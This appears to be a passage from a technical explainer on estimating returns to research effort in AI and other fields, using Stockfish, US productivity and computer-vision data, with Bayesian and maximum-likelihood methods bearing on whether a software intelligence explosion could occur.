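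Any such filter lets in irrelevant work. A paper that applies a standard network to chest X-rays could carry both vision tags without reducing the compute needed for ImageNet. The filter also misses papers on better general methods for training neural networks if they don't mention images. The reinforcement learning tag covers robotics, theory and older methods that don't use deep networks, while the efficiency estimate comes from Atari games.

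Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to these choices. Ideally they would have tried several input measures and kept the one that best explained how efficiency changed over time, but they had only one average growth rate for each field, so they could not compare the measures this way.

### Narrow and broad counts

Even with perfect tags, researchers still have to decide how much of the surrounding research to include. Erdil and colleagues point out that for chess engines, one could count the people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count starts from a low base and often grows much faster, which gives a lower r.

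In an invented example, 100 people work on a new type of model, out of 10,000 in machine learning as a whole. Ten years later there are 3,200 specialists out of 40,000, and efficiency has risen 16-fold, or four doublings. The number of specialists has doubled five times, so counting only them gives an r of 4/5, or 0.8. The whole field has doubled twice, so counting everyone gives an r of 4/2, or 2. If AI systems then took over all the research on fixed hardware, progress would slow down if r is 0.8 and speed up if r is 2.

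The true value is probably in between, because some outside research helps. If each outsider contributes 5% as much as a specialist, the effective number of researchers rises from 595 to 5,040, or about 3.1 doublings, and r is 1.3. If each contributes 1%, the number rises from 199 to 3,568, or about 4.2 doublings, and r is 0.96. Nobody has measured this percentage for a real field of AI.

### Ideas from other fields and from universities

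Residual connections show why outside research belongs in the count. A residual connection adds a network layer's input to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The Transformer uses residual connections throughout, but Ho and Whitfill note that the idea came largely from computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves out the researchers who developed it. Adding all vision papers would include too much, since most of them have nothing to do with language models.

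Chan and colleagues explain that leaving out a neighbouring field biases the estimate of r only if effort in that field grows at a different rate from effort in the field counted. If vision and language research had grown equally fast, a count of language papers alone would have given the right growth rate.

OpenAI's researchers often build on academic work, which a count of OpenAI's staff excludes. Ho and Whitfill think that the number of researchers and the supply of compute both grow more slowly in universities than in AI companies. They point out that companies own a rising share of the world's AI chip clusters and that universities produce a falling share of notable models. Including universities would therefore probably lower the growth rate of research input and raise the estimate of r.

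Company headcounts can also overstate growth in the world's research effort. When a company hires a professor who was already working on language models, its headcount rises by one without adding to the total effort.

How much r should rise depends on how useful academic research is to companies. Ho and Whitfill say it may be much less useful than companies' own work, because nobody knows whether an idea tested on a small model will work on a very large one. If so, counting only companies' research effort is more accurate. They don't attempt a correction, partly because nobody knows how much compute academic researchers have had over the years.

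### Staff growth at AI companies

Company headcounts have grown fast. Ho and Whitfill put the growth of OpenAI's staff since November 2022 at 0.85 a year, or 2.3-fold, though they write in a footnote that AI companies are "almost doubling" their staff each year, which would be a little under 0.69. Tadepalli also cites a rate of 0.88 for AI laboratories generally, from Epoch AI's data, and uses 0.86 as a central value. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected are less precise, with total staff at the leading laboratories growing two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, or 0.69 to 1.10. If efficiency grew at 1.1 a year, that range alone would allow an r between 1.0 and 1.6.

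These figures cover all employees, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that total headcount may not track the number of researchers. A company with a successful product also hires salespeople, lawyers and support staff. If those groups have grown faster than the research teams, research effort has grown more slowly than headcount, and r is higher than an estimate based on headcount. Tadepalli mentions a growth rate for software researchers of 110% a year, or 0.74 in log terms, but that figure comes from an economic model rather than a count of researchers.

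The gap between narrow and broad counts is much larger than the disagreement about OpenAI. According to Tadepalli, research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grow by only about 23% a year, a continuous rate of 0.21. Dividing Tadepalli's average efficiency growth of 0.92 by the narrow count's growth rate of 0.86 gives an r of 1.07, and dividing it by the sector-wide rate of 0.21 gives 4.4.

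Tadepalli's simulations draw the growth of research input from a range of 0.64 to 1.15, which excludes the sector-wide figure. The top of the range adds compute to the count. The bottom was set as far below 0.86 on a log scale as the top is above it, not measured separately. Tadepalli found that learning the true growth of research input would remove only 11% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, compared with 45% for the growth of efficiency. Research input would look more important if the range included the sector-wide figure.

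The effort and efficiency data also cover different periods. Tadepalli measures staff growth from late 2022, but the main evidence on efficiency covers April 2024 to November 2025. Ho and Whitfill compare OpenAI's growth since 2022 with an efficiency trend estimated largely on earlier models. This mismatch is harmless only if both growth rates have been steady.

### Researcher quality

A headcount treats every researcher as equal, but a growing field may have to recruit people who are less suited to the work than its existing researchers. Suppose a field grows from 100 researchers to 200, and the newcomers are half as productive as the original group. Headcount has doubled, but effective effort has risen by only 50%, or about 0.58 of a doubling. An estimate of r based on headcount would therefore be about 0.58 times the estimate based on effective effort.

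Dividing spending by average pay is meant to adjust for differences in researchers' ability. If employers pay people according to their ability, a researcher who earns twice the average counts as two. But Ekerdt and Wu, cited by Erdil and colleagues, argue that even this correction may fail, because the next person to enter research may be less productive than the average researcher in ways the wage figure doesn't capture.

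Whether to correct for researcher quality depends on how the estimate will be used. In a headcount-based estimate, a decline in quality lowers λ, just as duplicated work does. This is appropriate for predicting the effect of companies hiring more people, but less appropriate for a software intelligence explosion, where the additional researchers would be copies of an AI system. The copies would be equally able, although they might still duplicate each other's work.

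### AI systems as uncounted researchers

AI systems now do part of the research, and headcounts don't include them. Chan and colleagues report figures from Anthropic, a leading AI company, showing that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

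It is hard to convert such figures into research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collected several attempts:

- Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a self-reported gain of roughly fourfold.
- The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merged per person per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

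The trend is clearly upward, but people can misjudge their own productivity, and writing eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research. If researchers spend a third of their time writing code, reducing that time to zero would make them only 1.5 times as fast overall.

Spending would be a better guide, since what a company spends on AI labour indicates how much the company values that labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of research budgets goes on running AI systems as researchers, but they quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI labour is still a small part of total research spending and leave it out of their calculation. Tadepalli makes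 a similar assumption about the historical period.

Headcount is a reasonable measure of research effort for the older data, because the main efficiency estimate for language models ends in 2023, when AI systems contributed little to research. It becomes less accurate with each year of newer data. Suppose that in a recent year staff grew at 0.85 and AI tools doubled what each person could do. Research effort would have grown at 0.85 + 0.69 = 1.54. With efficiency growth of 1.1, r would be 0.7, while headcount alone would give 1.3. Analysts who replace the efficiency trend with a faster recent one but still divide by headcount growth may therefore overestimate r.

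### Lessons from the dispute over Bloom and colleagues

Bloom and colleagues' researcher counts have received more scrutiny than any counts of AI researchers. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and Applied Divinity Studies argue that four adjustments could eliminate the estimated 18-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law.

They begin by excluding research unrelated to semiconductors, which reduces the rise in effort to 8-fold. Then they suppose that the industry found twice as many uses for semiconductors, so that only half the remaining effort went into denser chips, which leaves a 4-fold rise. Next they suppose that the best people moved into software, and that the typical semiconductor researcher slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability. From studies of the careers of mathematically gifted children, they estimate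 that this would cut ideas per person by a factor of four, so effort would not have risen. Finally, they suppose that ageing, bureaucratic companies made researchers half as effective, which would mean effort fell by half.

Guzey and colleagues present this as a hypothetical exercise and say they find it implausible that the number of researchers needed to double chip density stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues had already made the first adjustment as an alternative to their headline figure. The other three are suppositions that all lower the total, but better computers and design software presumably made each researcher more productive, which would raise it again. The last adjustment also differs from the others because bureaucracy affects what researchers achieve, not how many there are.

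Still, r can depend heavily on how research effort is counted. The 18-fold rise in effort gives an r of about 5, but an 8-fold rise gives 7 and a 4-fold rise gives more than 10. Erdil and colleagues also partly agree with the critics, because in a statistical test they found only weak evidence that Bloom and colleagues' researcher count affects US productivity at all.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object to comparing research with productivity growth in the same year. In agriculture, where they have the most data, research can take decades to have its full effect. Economists usually model this with a stock of knowledge, K, built up from past research spending, R:

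K in year t = w₀ × R in year t + w₁ × R one year earlier + w₂ × R two years earlier + …

The weights (w₀, w₁ and so on) start near zero, rise as farmers adopt the results, and then decline as the knowledge becomes obsolete. One standard version spreads the effect over 35 years and another over 50. Some research only keeps yields from falling, for example by replacing crop varieties that pests have evolved to overcome. With constant spending, K eventually stops growing and so does productivity, even though each year's research contributes as much as before. Bloom and colleagues would record this as falling research productivity.

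Alston and Pardey also argue that dividing total research spending by a wage is a risky way to measure effort, especially over long periods, because labour is not the only input to research. They object, too, that investment in intellectual property is a stock rather than a yearly flow of effort. This second objection is weaker, because national accounts treat gross investment as a flow.

Alston and Pardey's own measure of research effort, based on research spending and a purpose-built price index, rose about 17-fold between 1935 and 2015. By this measure, productivity growth per unit of research fell by a factor of 38 between 1935 and 2005, close to the factor of 42 in the data of Bloom and colleagues. Alston and Pardey accept that this ratio has fallen sharply and dispute only that it measures how productive researchers are.

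Obsolescence is less of a problem for software, since a published algorithm doesn't stop working the way a pest-resistant crop does. Delays are also shorter, and a constant delay doesn't change the growth-rate ratio if research effort grows steadily, because last year's effort grew at the same rate as this year's. A delay does change the ratio when hiring speeds up. If new ideas take a year or two to reach finished models, some of the efficiency gains of 2023 and 2024 came from the smaller, perhaps more slowly growing teams from before ChatGPT. Dividing those gains by the growth of staff since ChatGPT would make the estimate of r too low.

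## Estimating returns from growth rates and from long time series

The growth-rate ratio gives a quick estimate of r. A record of efficiency and research input over many years also allows separate estimates of λ and β, and a check on whether research input affects progress at all. Erdil and colleagues had such records for the chess engine Stockfish and for the US economy. The growth-rate ratio worked fairly well for the economy and badly for Stockfish.

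### The growth-rate ratio

Let g_A be the growth rate of efficiency and g_I the growth rate of research input. Taking logarithms of both sides of the Jones law and differentiating with respect to time gives the rate at which g_A itself changes:

growth rate of g_A = λ × g_I − β × g_A

Growing research input speeds progress up (the λ × g_I term), and growing difficulty slows it down (the β × g_A term). With steady growth the left side is zero, which gives

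r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues report that efficiency grew at a rate of 0.92 a year and the number of authors at about 0.64, a ratio of 1.45. Over ten years, efficiency doubled about 13.3 times and the number of authors doubled about 9.2 times.

Calculating the ratio requires only the values of A and I at the start and end of a period. For the leading AI companies, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so they roughly estimate r as ln 3/ln 3 = 1. They consider steady growth a reasonable assumption for the past, because algorithmic progress has been smooth, but they don't expect it to hold if AI systems start to accelerate research.

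In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill also had to assume a constant rate of software progress, and they call the evidence for it "quite weak".

### When growth is not steady

The equation for the growth rate of g_A also shows how far the ratio goes wrong when progress speeds up or slows down:

g_A/g_I = r − (growth rate of g_A)/(β × g_I)

The ratio is too high if progress is slowing and too low if it is accelerating. Suppose β is 0.5, research input grows at 0.6 a year, and the growth rate of efficiency is rising by 10% a year. The ratio is too low by 0.1/(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.33. An error of that size could put an estimate below 1 when the true value is above 1.

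The method fails completely when research input doesn't grow. A laboratory with a constant staff still makes discoveries, so efficiency keeps rising, but g_I is zero and the ratio is infinite whatever the true r. Very slow staff growth causes nearly as much trouble. In a field where λ is 0.5 and β is 1, the true r is 0.5. If A starts at 1 and initially rises by 0.5 a year, and staff grow by 1% a year, A reaches about 6.1 after ten years. Its average growth rate is 0.18, and dividing by 0.01 gives an estimate of 18. If staff had shrunk by 1% a year, the estimate would have been about −18.

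Using cumulative research in the ratio, as in Forethought's definition of r, avoids the infinite answer but introduces a different error. If a field has had the same number of researchers since it began, cumulative research is proportional to time, and A^β eventually is too. Efficiency then doubles 1/β times for each doubling of cumulative research, and 1/β equals r only if λ is 1. In the example above, this method would give 1 instead of 0.5. The method also requires an estimate of all the research done before the data begin, which may be hard to get.

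A field can take a long time to settle into steady growth. When g_A is close to its steady rate, the gap between them shrinks at a rate of about λ × g_I a year. If λ is 1 and research input grows at 0.64 a year, as the number of vision authors did, the gap halves in about 13 months. If λ is 0.4 and research input grows at 0.2 a year, halving takes nearly nine years, and the ratio can be misleading for a decade or more. Erdil and colleagues prove that if research input keeps rising, the ratio of average growth rates gets closer to r as λ increases. When λ is large, the most recent research contributes most of the progress, so efficiency closely follows current research input.

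### Using more than two points in time

Under the Jones law, the rise in A^β over any period equals β × θ times the sum of I^λ over that period, whether or not growth is steady. Each interval between two measurements of A therefore provides one equation. The law has three unknown parameters (θ, β and λ), so three intervals are enough if the law holds exactly and research input is known throughout. In practice, random variation adds at least one more unknown, so more data is needed.

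If λ is known, two intervals are enough to estimate β, because dividing one equation by the other removes θ. Suppose a laboratory with a constant staff has an efficiency of 1 at the start, 4 after five years and 7 after ten. The sum of I^λ over ten years is twice the sum over five, so 7^β − 1 must be twice 4^β − 1, which is true when β is 1, since 6 is twice 3. Because research input never changed, the growth-rate ratio would be infinite for the same data, and λ can't be estimated from them.

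Bloom and colleagues used a simpler approximation, setting λ to 1 and dividing the rate at which research productivity fell by the growth rate of A. For Moore's law, those rates were 6.8% and 35% a year, which gives a β of about 0.2. For the US economy, research productivity fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 5.1% a year. Most of the fall came from a 23-fold rise in research effort, and the remaining factor of about 1.8 came from slower productivity growth. A β of 3.4 corresponds to productivity growth of about 1.5% a year.

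Unlike the growth-rate ratio, this calculation accounts for a slowdown. Erdil and colleagues estimate its error at a few percent for the US data. They still recommend against using it, because the error grows when analysts have to average over long periods to smooth out noise, and the exact equation requires no more information.

### Regression

With many short intervals, analysts can estimate both exponents by ordinary linear regression. Taking logarithms of the Jones law turns it into a sum:

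ln(growth rate of A) ≈ ln θ − β × ln(A at the start of the interval) + λ × ln(average I during the interval) + error

A regression chooses the values of ln θ, β and λ that make the errors as small as possible. Three invented intervals show where the information comes from:

| A at the start | Research input | Growth rate of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 400 | 0.4 |

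Between A = 1 and A = 4, growth halved while research input stayed the same, so quadrupling A halves growth and β is 0.5. By A = 16, A had quadrupled again, which alone would have reduced growth to 0.2. But research input had also quadrupled, and growth was still 0.4. The extra input must have doubled growth, so λ is also 0.5 and r is 1.

The regression works only if research input changes little within each interval, because the law depends on the average of I^λ, while the regression uses the average of I, raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.5 and input is 100 for half the interval and 400 for the other half, the average of I^λ is 15, but the regression would use the square root of 250, which is 15.8.

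Efficiency also has to rise in every interval, since zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm. US productivity, for example, fell between 1976 and 1983. Longer intervals would remove some of the falls, but research input would then change more within each interval.

### Random shocks and jumps

Maximum likelihood estimation can handle series that sometimes fall. The analyst writes an equation for progress that includes random variation, calculates how probable the observed series is under given parameter values, and searches for the values that make it most probable.

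Erdil and colleagues developed several equations of this kind. In the most general ones, the Jones law sets the average pace of progress, small random shocks push efficiency up or down, and occasional jumps represent breakthroughs. A random process with these components is called a Lévy process. If an equation leaves out jumps, a single breakthrough can distort the estimates, because its effect has to be attributed to more research or easier problems.

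The estimates also depend on whether researchers' luck is assumed to be independent or shared. Independent luck partly averages out in a large team, but team size doesn't reduce the effect of luck that everyone shares, which might come from a new technique that helps them all at once. Erdil and colleagues found that choosing between these assumptions changes the estimates of λ, β and r substantially, and there is little theoretical reason to prefer either one.

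The equation for both Stockfish and the US economy includes random variation that increases with expected progress. When there are no jumps, a month with four times as much expected progress has random shocks typically twice as large. The standard errors, which measure the typical size of an estimate's random error, come from a bootstrap. It refits the equation to 100 random resamples of the data and uses the spread of the results as the standard error.

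### The Stockfish chess engine

Stockfish is a free chess program and one of the strongest in the world. Its developers regularly measure how much new versions gain in Elo, the rating scale used in chess. They have also measured how much Elo the program gains from extra computing time. Erdil and colleagues combined the two to calculate how much extra computing time each improvement was worth:

efficiency gain = exp(Elo gain/143)

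About 99 Elo points therefore count as a doubling of efficiency. The conversion is needed because the Jones law suits quantities that grow exponentially when research grows exponentially, and Elo tends to rise by a number of points rather than by a percentage. The result measures inference efficiency rather than training efficiency.

The data contain 255 usable measurements of efficiency from 2013 to 2023. Research input is the daily number of tests on Fishtest, the developers' testing platform. The best fit had a λ of 0.392 (standard error 0.079), which means that doubling the number of tests would make progress about 1.31 times as fast. It had a β of 0.476 (standard error 0.066), which means that each doubling of efficiency would reduce the growth rate to about 0.72 of its previous value. The estimate of r is 0.825 (standard error 0.15).

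To check whether research input matters, Erdil and colleagues compared this fit with one in which λ was fixed at zero. If the number of tests had no effect, chance would produce an improvement in fit this large only about 0.4% of the time (p = 0.004). They also fitted both versions to the first 80% of the data and used them to predict the rest. The version that included research input assigned the remaining data about 16 times the probability that the other version did, a modest advantage.

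The estimate of r is 0.825, and Tadepalli converts its standard error into a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12, so the data don't rule out a value above 1. Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than its estimates for other kinds of software because the data are much better. It calls the estimate weak evidence against a software intelligence explosion if AI research resembles chess-engine research.

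The standard error leaves out an important source of uncertainty, the conversion from Elo to efficiency. If a doubling of computing time were worth fewer Elo points, the same rise in Elo would represent more doublings of efficiency, so the estimate of β would fall in proportion and r would rise. At 82 points per doubling instead of 99, r would be 1. The figure of 143 in the formula is probably reasonable, since it came from a major contributor to Stockfish, but if it were moderately too high, r would be above 1.

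The largest improvement in the data is also hard to attribute to the tests. In 2020, Stockfish's developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions, and efficiency jumped. Neural networks came from decades of research outside chess, which the number of Fishtest tests doesn't measure. Allowing for jumps keeps this event from dominating the fit, but we can't infer much from one jump about how often jumps happen.

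Efficiency grew at 0.55 a year and the number of tests at 0.23, so the growth-rate ratio is 0.55/0.23, or 2.4. This is almost three times the maximum likelihood estimate, which is below 1.

The fitted exponents explain the difference. With tests growing at 0.23 a year, an r of 0.825 would support steady efficiency growth of 0.19 a year, about a third of the actual rate. Rising research input was adding 0.392 × 0.23 = 0.09 a year to the growth rate of g_A, while increasing difficulty was subtracting 0.476 × 0.55 = 0.26. Apart from random shocks, g_A should therefore have been falling at about 0.17 a year. Estimating r from the ratio of growth rates assumes that research input could sustain this temporarily fast progress.

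### US productivity

For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues reanalysed data that Bloom and colleagues collected. The output is total factor productivity, which measures how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, and the input is the effective number of researchers. Yearly figures from 1948 to 2014 provide 66 observations. Erdil and colleagues again used maximum likelihood, this time without jumps.

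The best estimate of r was 0.245, compared with about 0.32 in the published version of Bloom and colleagues' paper. The growth-rate ratio was similar, at 0.27 (productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%). The ratio works better here than for Stockfish because growth was closer to steady. With the fitted values, research input added about 0.07 a year to the growth rate of g_A and difficulty subtracted about 0.08, so the two nearly cancelled.

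The separate exponents are much less certain, with β estimated at 5.42 (standard error 2.51) and λ at 1.33 (standard error 0.82).

| | Stockfish | US productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 255 | 66 |
| β (standard error) | 0.476 (0.066) | 5.42 (2.51) |
| λ (standard error) | 0.392 (0.079) | 1.33 (0.82) |
| r by maximum likelihood | 0.825 | 0.245 |
| Growth-rate ratio | 2.4 | 0.27 |
| p-value for an effect of research input | 0.004 | 0.13 |

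The US data don't show a statistically significant effect of research input. If research input had no effect, chance would still produce an improvement in fit this large about 13% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. In the bootstrap, 6 of the 100 resamples gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes more researchers raised US productivity must have reasons other than these data.

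Research may still have had an effect, which the test could easily miss because research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly. Almost any other series that grew by about 5% a year over the period would probably have fitted about as well as the number of researchers. So an r of about 0.25 is a reasonable estimate if the number of researchers is the right input, but the data provide little support for that assumption.

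### Why λ and β are hard to separate

Very different values of β and λ can produce the same history. For example, r is 0.7 both when β is 0.5 and λ is 0.35 and when β is 2 and λ is 1.4. If research input grows at a steady 0.3 a year, efficiency grows at 0.21 a year in both cases, so no amount of data from this period could show which values are correct.

The two cases differ only when something disturbs the steady growth. The table shows what happens if research input suddenly doubles and then keeps growing at 0.3 a year.

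| | β = 0.5, λ = 0.35 | β = 2, λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Efficiency growth before the doubling | 0.21 a year | 0.21 a year |
| Efficiency growth just after the doubling | 0.27 a year | 0.55 a year |
| Time until half the extra growth has gone | 5.5 years | 9 months |
| Eventual gain in efficiency over the old path | 1.62 times | 1.62 times |

The doubling eventually raises efficiency by the same factor, 2^0.7, but most of the gain comes much sooner when the exponents are larger. The difference in timing would matter a great deal in forecasting what happens when AI systems suddenly add to the research workforce.

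Statisticians call this problem collinearity: two explanatory variables move together so closely that a regression can't separate their effects. In the US data, the correlation between research input and productivity is 0.974, where 1 would mean that they move together perfectly. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the loss of information:

effective observations = observations × (1 − correlation²)

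With 66 observations and a correlation of 0.974, the result is about 3, so 66 years of data separate λ from β about as well as three years in which research input and productivity varied independently. This loss of information affects the estimates of λ and β much more than the estimate of r. Both exponents have small standard errors in the Stockfish data because the number of tests varied more independently of efficiency.

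The same unevenness made the growth-rate ratio fail for Stockfish. An analyst needs uneven growth to estimate λ and β separately, but the ratio is reliable only when growth is steady. An average growth rate alone doesn't show whether growth was steady.

One way around collinearity is to take λ from outside the data. Bloom and colleagues set it to 1. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of economic studies by Sequeira and Neves (2020), which found that parallel research effort has fairly strong diminishing returns. This suggests that λ is below 1, but it is unclear whether a value from studies of countries and industries applies to AI laboratories. Tadepalli avoids the problem by writing the conditions for a software intelligence explosion in terms of ratios such as λ/β, which can be estimated from growth rates. This works only if both growth rates were constant over the period studied.

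### The standard error of a ratio

The bootstrap for US productivity gave a standard error of 17.4 for r, against an estimate of 0.245. The standard error is this large because r is λ divided by β, and β is so uncertain that it comes out close to zero in some resamples, which gives very large positive or negative values of r.

A single extreme resample can make the standard error very large. If 99 resamples gave an r of about 0.25 and one gave 174, the standard error would be about 17.4. Another set of 100 resamples could give a standard error of 3 or 300. Erdil and colleagues note that the true standard error is infinite, because λ and β roughly follow bell curves and the ratio of two such quantities produces extreme values too often for the standard error to converge.

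The standard error of 17.4 is so large because resamples with a negative λ gave extreme results. It doesn't mean that r could plausibly be 17. Among the resamples with a positive λ, the median r was 0.251 and the standard error was only 0.056. Leaving out the negative values is sensible, since few people think that hiring researchers slows productivity growth. But it assumes part of the answer, that research input has a positive effect, so 0.056 makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

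The Stockfish estimate doesn't have this problem. Its β is about seven standard errors above zero, compared with about two for US productivity, so it is almost never close to zero in a resample. When β is less certain, the median and a range of percentiles describe r better than a standard error does, because one extreme value hardly affects them.

### Reverse causation

All these methods treat research input as a cause of progress, but progress can also increase research input. People often move into a field because it is progressing quickly, and companies hire more staff when they expect results. Research input and progress then rise together even if the additional researchers contribute little, which makes the estimate of λ too high. Conversely, if developers work hardest when they are stuck, high research input coincides with slow progress and the estimate is too low.

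After Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, developers may have run more tests because they had more promising changes to try. The regression would then attribute progress to the tests that came from the neural network. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that reverse causation could overturn their finding that research input affects Stockfish's progress, despite the p-value of 0.004. A small p-value makes coincidence an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show which variable caused the other.

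The growth-rate ratio is even more vulnerable, because it can be calculated whether or not research input has any effect. Suppose efficiency in some field grows at 0.9 a year entirely because of techniques borrowed from elsewhere, and this success attracts researchers, whose number grows at 0.6 a year. The ratio is 1.5, even though doubling the number of researchers would not improve efficiency at all.

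Economists usually deal with reverse causation by finding an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing research input. For Stockfish, an example might be a volunteer withdrawing many computers from Fishtest for personal reasons. If progress slowed afterwards, the fall in testing would be the likely cause. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument but found none that was both plausible and supported by enough data. Instruments also tend to make estimates noisier, so using one would be unlikely to produce a statistically significant result for US productivity.

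An experiment that assigns research input at random would remove the problem, because a field's prospects couldn't influence how much input it receives. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could also vary the amount of labour each team receives. They expect this to be expensive, and propose using AI systems in place of some human staff to reduce the cost.

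## Getting a posterior distribution from a single growth rate

For computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, the published data give one average growth rate of efficiency per field. Including random variation in the Jones law adds a fourth unknown parameter, σ, to θ, β and λ. Infinitely many combinations of these parameters match a single growth rate equally well, so maximum likelihood has no unique answer. Erdil and colleagues instead used Bayesian inference, which works even with fewer observations than parameters because a prior distribution supplies the missing information. Ho and Whitfill later applied the same procedure to counts of papers and added language models.

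The calculation rests on Bayes' rule:

posterior probability = prior probability × likelihood / probability of the data

The likelihood is the probability of the observed change in efficiency given particular parameter values. Calculating it requires a version of the law that specifies how much progress can vary by chance.

### Adding random shocks to the law

Erdil and colleagues used this equation:

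dA/A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ × dt + σ × A^(−β/2) × I^(λ/2) × dW

The left side is the proportional change in efficiency over a very short time, dt. The first term on the right is the Jones law, which sets the average pace. The second term adds random shocks, where σ sets their size and dW is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of √dt.

The exponents in the second term are half those in the first, so shocks grow with the square root of expected progress, as in the equation for the US economy. The reasoning is that a year of research with four times the expected progress resembles four ordinary years, over which good and bad luck partly cancel out.

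Erdil and colleagues chose this form for a practical reason. The likelihood depends on the probability that efficiency moves from its first value to its last, which may be ten years later and thousands of times higher. For most equations with random shocks, there is no known exact formula for that probability. Approximations that treat A as roughly constant between observations work for frequent data like Stockfish's, but not for a ten-year gap.

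This equation does have an exact formula. Replacing A with X = A^β and measuring time by accumulated research, s (the sum of I^λ over time), gives

dX = c × ds + β × σ × √X × dW, where c = β × θ + β × (β − 1) × σ²/2

and dW now has a standard deviation of √ds. Mathematicians call this a Feller diffusion, and finance researchers use a version of it to model interest rates. Its shocks shrink as X approaches zero, which keeps X from becoming negative. The constant c must be positive, which requires θ to be greater than σ² × (1 − β)/2. This restricts θ only when β is below 1.

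*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) gives the formula, as part of a model of world economic output since 10,000 BCE. The probability distribution of the final X is a weighted average of gamma distributions, a standard family of curves for positive quantities, and a computer can evaluate it directly. Roodman tested the method on 10,000 simulated histories. The fitting procedure converged about 97% of the time, and in those cases it recovered the main exponent with almost no bias. However, each history had 36 observations, and there is only one for each AI field.

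Roodman acknowledges that this convenient equation may misjudge how random progress is, because the same exponent governs both the average pace and the size of the shocks. The equation also leaves out the sudden jumps that Erdil and colleagues allowed for in Stockfish, so a breakthrough such as the Transformer has to count as a run of small lucky shocks.

### Priors for λ and β

Erdil and colleagues gave λ and β the same prior, a half-Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1. Its density is

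2/(π × (1 + x²)) for x above 0

The prior has a median of 1 and a 90% range of 0.08 to 12.7. Its density falls slowly, leaving a 6% chance of a value above 10. Erdil and colleagues recommend a vague prior like this because analysts usually know something about the data already, and building that knowledge into the prior before updating on the same data would count the evidence twice.

Although the prior is otherwise vague, it rules out negative values, which amounts to assuming that more research always speeds up progress and that ideas always get harder to find. The US productivity data were too weak to establish the first assumption, and a single growth rate can't test either.

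The priors on λ and β imply a prior on r, with density

(4/π²) × ln(r)/(r² − 1)

Because λ and β have identical priors, the prior on r has a median of 1. Its 90% range is 0.027 to 37.5, a factor of about 1,400, and only 27% of the probability lies between 0.5 and 2.

### Scaling θ and σ

The numerical values of θ and σ depend on the units. Measuring time in months instead of years divides θ by 12, and counting authors in thousands multiplies it by 1,000^λ. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 1 would therefore mean something different in each set of units.

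Erdil and colleagues removed this problem by setting A and I to 1 at the start of the data and choosing a time scale:

time scale = 1/(r × growth rate of research input)

scaled θ = θ × time scale

scaled σ = σ × √(time scale)

For a given λ and β, the steady growth rate of efficiency is r × the growth rate of research input. The time scale is the inverse of this rate, so a rate of 0.6 a year gives a time scale of 1.67 years. Scaled θ is the initial growth rate of efficiency divided by the steady rate, so a value of 0.5 means that efficiency starts out growing at half its steady rate.

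Scaled σ has a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 1. So does scaled θ, except that its prior shifts upwards when β is below 1 to keep c positive. In typical draws from the prior, research input and efficiency therefore both grow exponentially. Erdil and colleagues wanted this because they had seen that pattern in many fields.

The prior on σ allows for a lot of luck. When scaled θ and scaled σ are both 1, the typical shock over one time scale is initially as large as the expected progress. We can't separate luck from the underlying trend with one observation, so this prior partly determines how wide the posterior for r is.

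### The likelihood of one observation

For computer vision, the 13.3 doublings over ten years amount to an increase of about 10,300-fold. The data are the starting value of 1, the final value of 10,300 and the number of authors in the years between.

To find the likelihood for one set of parameter values, the computer adds up I^λ over the ten years to get the accumulated research, s. It then raises 10,300 to the power β to get the final X and evaluates the density of X at that value. Finally, it multiplies the result by β × A^(β−1) to convert the density for X into a density for A.

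A simpler case shows how the observation carries information about r. If research input grows steadily by a total factor of G and there are no shocks, the law becomes

(final A)^β = 1 + scaled θ × (G^λ − 1)

When scaled θ is 1, this reduces to final A = G^r. The likelihood is then high only for values of λ and β whose ratio is close to the growth-rate ratio.

### Why the data determine r better than λ or β

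For example, suppose research input in some field doubled twice while efficiency doubled four times, so the ratio of their growth rates is 2. Suppose also that λ and β can each be 0.5, 1, 2 or 4, with all 16 combinations equally probable beforehand. With scaled θ fixed at 1, each combination predicts 2 × λ/β doublings of efficiency.

Suppose also that luck shifts the number of doublings by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1. (The full equation gives roughly this much variation when λ, β, scaled θ and scaled σ are all 1.) The likelihood, relative to that of a perfect prediction, is then exp(−error²/2). For example, if λ and β are both 1, the prediction is two doublings, the error is 2 and the relative likelihood is exp(−2), or about 0.135.

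| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
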